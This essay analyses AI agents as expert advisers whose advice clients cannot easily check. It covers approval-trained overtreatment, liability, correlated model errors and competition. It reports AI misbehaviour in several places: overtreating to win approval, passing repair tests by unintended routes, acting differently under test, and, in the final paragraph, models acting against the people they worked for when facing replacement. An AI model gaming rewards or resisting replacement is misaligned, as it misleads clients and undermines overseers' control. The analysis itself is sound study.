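Training a system on clients' approval may teach it to overtreat. Suppose that half of all problems are big, that a diagnosis is right 90 per cent of the time, and that the big treatment fixes both big and small problems. An honest agent follows its diagnosis, so it wrongly supplies the small treatment in 5 per cent of cases. If clients approve whenever their problem goes away, the honest agent gets 95 per cent approval, while an agent that always supplies the big treatment gets 100 per cent. Clients could give lower ratings for expensive treatments, but they would then also penalise agents for supplying necessary ones.

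Christiano made a similar distinction in the passage that Hanson criticised. A system can learn by trial and error how to convince Bob to vote for Alice, because it can see whether he does, but it cannot learn this way whether electing her would help create the society he wants. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare the goals that designers set for an AI to a contract, which can never cover every situation. Better knowledge of people's wishes would fill some of the gaps, but not those about the state of the cooler.

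Unlike a car or a tooth, a faulty program can be copied, so the company that has it can try the patch on a copy and see whether the fault goes away. If it does, the company has learnt something about what it needed, at almost no cost. This works only for faults that show up quickly.

### Who is liable, and whose reputation is at stake

Liability was the rule that worked among students. It requires someone who can tell that the service failed and someone who can pay. A court cannot fine an AI agent that owns nothing, so the developer, the business that adapted the model or the person who gave the instruction has to be liable, and each can blame the others.

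Liability gives a provider less reason to prevent mistakes when clients may fail to recover their losses. Suppose a mistake costs the client €10,000 and she has a one-in-ten chance of recovering the money. The provider then expects to pay €1,000 and has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the mistake. Liability for only one kind of error also biases advice, as may have happened with the chatbots that warned patients against drugs but freely recommended tests.

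A company can create a kind of liability by contract if it pays for a repair only when the program passes a set of tests. The agent then has to satisfy only those tests, which may cover less than the company needs, and it may find a way to pass them that nobody thought to exclude.

Reputation did little for clients in the laboratory or at garages, because a customer who has paid for a needless repair is usually satisfied. An AI model has a much longer record than any mechanic because it serves so many people, and someone who could compare all their cases might notice that it recommends rewrites twice as often as its rivals. But developers replace their models frequently, and each new version inherits the old one's reputation. A model that its developer is about to retire is also in the same position as an expert in the last round of the game. Any reputation worth protecting belongs to the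 developer, which may care more about complaints than about overtreatment that nobody notices.

### When two advisers make the same mistake

A second opinion from another AI system takes seconds and may cost a few cents. Its value depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong with probability q, and let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The probability that both are wrong is

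q² + r q(1 − q).

The first part is what chance alone would produce. The second follows from the definition of correlation, because q(1 − q) is the variance of a single adviser's errors.

A convenient value for q is 28 per cent, the figure from the Zurich dentists. In the earlier calculation, one dentist's recommendation raised the probability that a patient needed a filling from 25 to 54 per cent. The table shows how much a second recommendation adds.

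| Correlation between errors | Both recommend a needless filling | Chance he needs it after two recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 65% |
| 1 | 28% | 54% |

If the errors always coincide, he has learnt nothing from the second visit.

Several teams have measured how far AI models share their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were usually right, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine older models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The last two columns of the table come from applying the formula to the average error rates.

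| Models and task | Error rate | Correlation | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong at this correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, general questions | 8% | 0.56 | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety questions | 29% | 0.60 | 8% | 21% |
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 32% | 0.39 | 11% | 19% |

On the general questions, Hossain and colleagues found that these models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would, close to what the formula gives.

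Adding more advisers helps little when they tend to make the same mistakes. A panel of n advisers provides about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent advisers, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

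More capable models may share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on a mistake more often.

The highest figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models when forecasting the answers to 568 questions about future events, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, from the forecast, so two forecasters who answer "50 per cent" to every question have perfectly correlated errors without sharing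 any false belief. The human figures come from another study and may use a different measure.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object more generally that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank, and some of it reversed. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a blind spot that all the models share looks the same as a hard question. Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from weaker models instead, and the correlation between the leading models hardly changed on the general questions.

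The reason two models make the same mistake matters when the client chooses a second adviser. If the question is hard for everyone, a human expert may fail as well. If the models share a blind spot, she should look for a different kind of adviser, even a less able one. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of leading models and much weaker ones had a correlation of only 0.07. By the same kind of calculation, a leading model and a weak one would both be wrong on about 4.8 per cent of the general questions, compared with 5.3 per cent for two leading models from different companies. But the weak model is wrong a third of the time, so the two advisers would disagree in 35 per cent of cases instead of 11, and the client would have to settle each disagreement.

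These are unintentional mistakes about questions with a known answer. A shared slant would be harder to detect. The six chatbots all recommended tests more freely than drugs, so a user who checked one chatbot's advice against another's would have found that they agreed.

### Competition between AI advisers

Advisers with different interests can be more useful than advisers with different abilities, because one may reveal what another would hide. Natalie Collina and co-authors (2025) studied a client who consults several AI advisers, none of which shares her goals. They proved that she can do almost as well as with one perfectly loyal adviser if her goals are close to a weighted average of theirs and some further assumptions hold about what she can learn from talking to them.

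In the earlier example of flood defences, suppose one adviser wants the minister to spend 0.1 too much and another wants her to spend 0.1 too little. The average of their interests equals hers. If both want her to spend too much, no weighted average of their interests will match hers, even if she adds a third adviser who also wants her to spend too much.

The result therefore depends on how varied AI advisers' interests are. Competing companies train them, which should make their interests more varied. But every provider that charges by the token gains from long answers, and every developer worries about the same lawsuits. A client might do better to add an adviser with an opposing interest, such as one whose provider earns a share of whatever she saves.

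Competition can also fail without anybody planning it. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which separate pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence from German petrol stations after 2017 is similar. Hanson himself lists easy coordination between agents among the things that make agency problems worse. Such coordination matters for credence goods because several of the good outcomes in the theory rely on experts undercutting each other. On the other hand, a company can copy an AI agent at little cost, whereas a good mechanic takes years to train. Carlier and Davidson expected this to limit rents, since a client who can choose among many identical agents need not overpay any of them.

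### Where AI agents have an advantage

Designers can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely, as Hadfield and Koh note, whereas nobody can choose a surgeon's motives. A company can also publish the instructions it gives its agent. In Erlei's experiment, markets without rules did best when experts had chosen the AI's objective and clients could see it.

Outside a laboratory, the published objective may not be the one the system pursues. Today's systems acquire much of their behaviour in training, and Hadfield and Koh write that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They mention a model that researchers had trained only to write insecure computer code. It also began suggesting that a user with marital problems hire an assassin, which no one would have foreseen from published instructions.

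A stronger advantage is that chatbots can be tested repeatedly. The Zurich study used 180 dental appointments, and its estimate of 28 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A tester could put 10,000 varied cases to a chatbot in an afternoon and reduce that margin to less than one point. The result would apply only to that version of the chatbot, and only if signs of a test don't change its behaviour.

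Testers can also find a bias without knowing the right answer, which is rarely possible with people. Suppose a chatbot recommends one of two pension funds. The tester runs the same 1,000 clients through it twice, telling it in the instructions first that fund A pays a commission and then that fund B does. If it recommends A to 60 per cent of clients the first time and 40 per cent the second, the commission has changed the advice for at least a fifth of them, whichever fund was better. Economists had to wait for Medicare to redraw its fee areas before they could make such a comparison with doctors. The test does not reveal sincere errors, because they are the same in both runs. It may also miss a bias that comes from training, because changing the instructions may not remove it.

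Finally, an AI agent that recommends a rewrite gets nothing for it unless somebody has arranged a reward, whereas a surgeon who recommends an operation usually has a stake in the answer. The company behind the agent may still profit from the extra tokens or from advertising. The agent may also have a stake of its own. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models acted against the interests of the people they worked for after learning that these people planned to replace them. If an agent recommends keeping itself in service because it has such a stake, a ban on commissions would not remove the conflict of interest.
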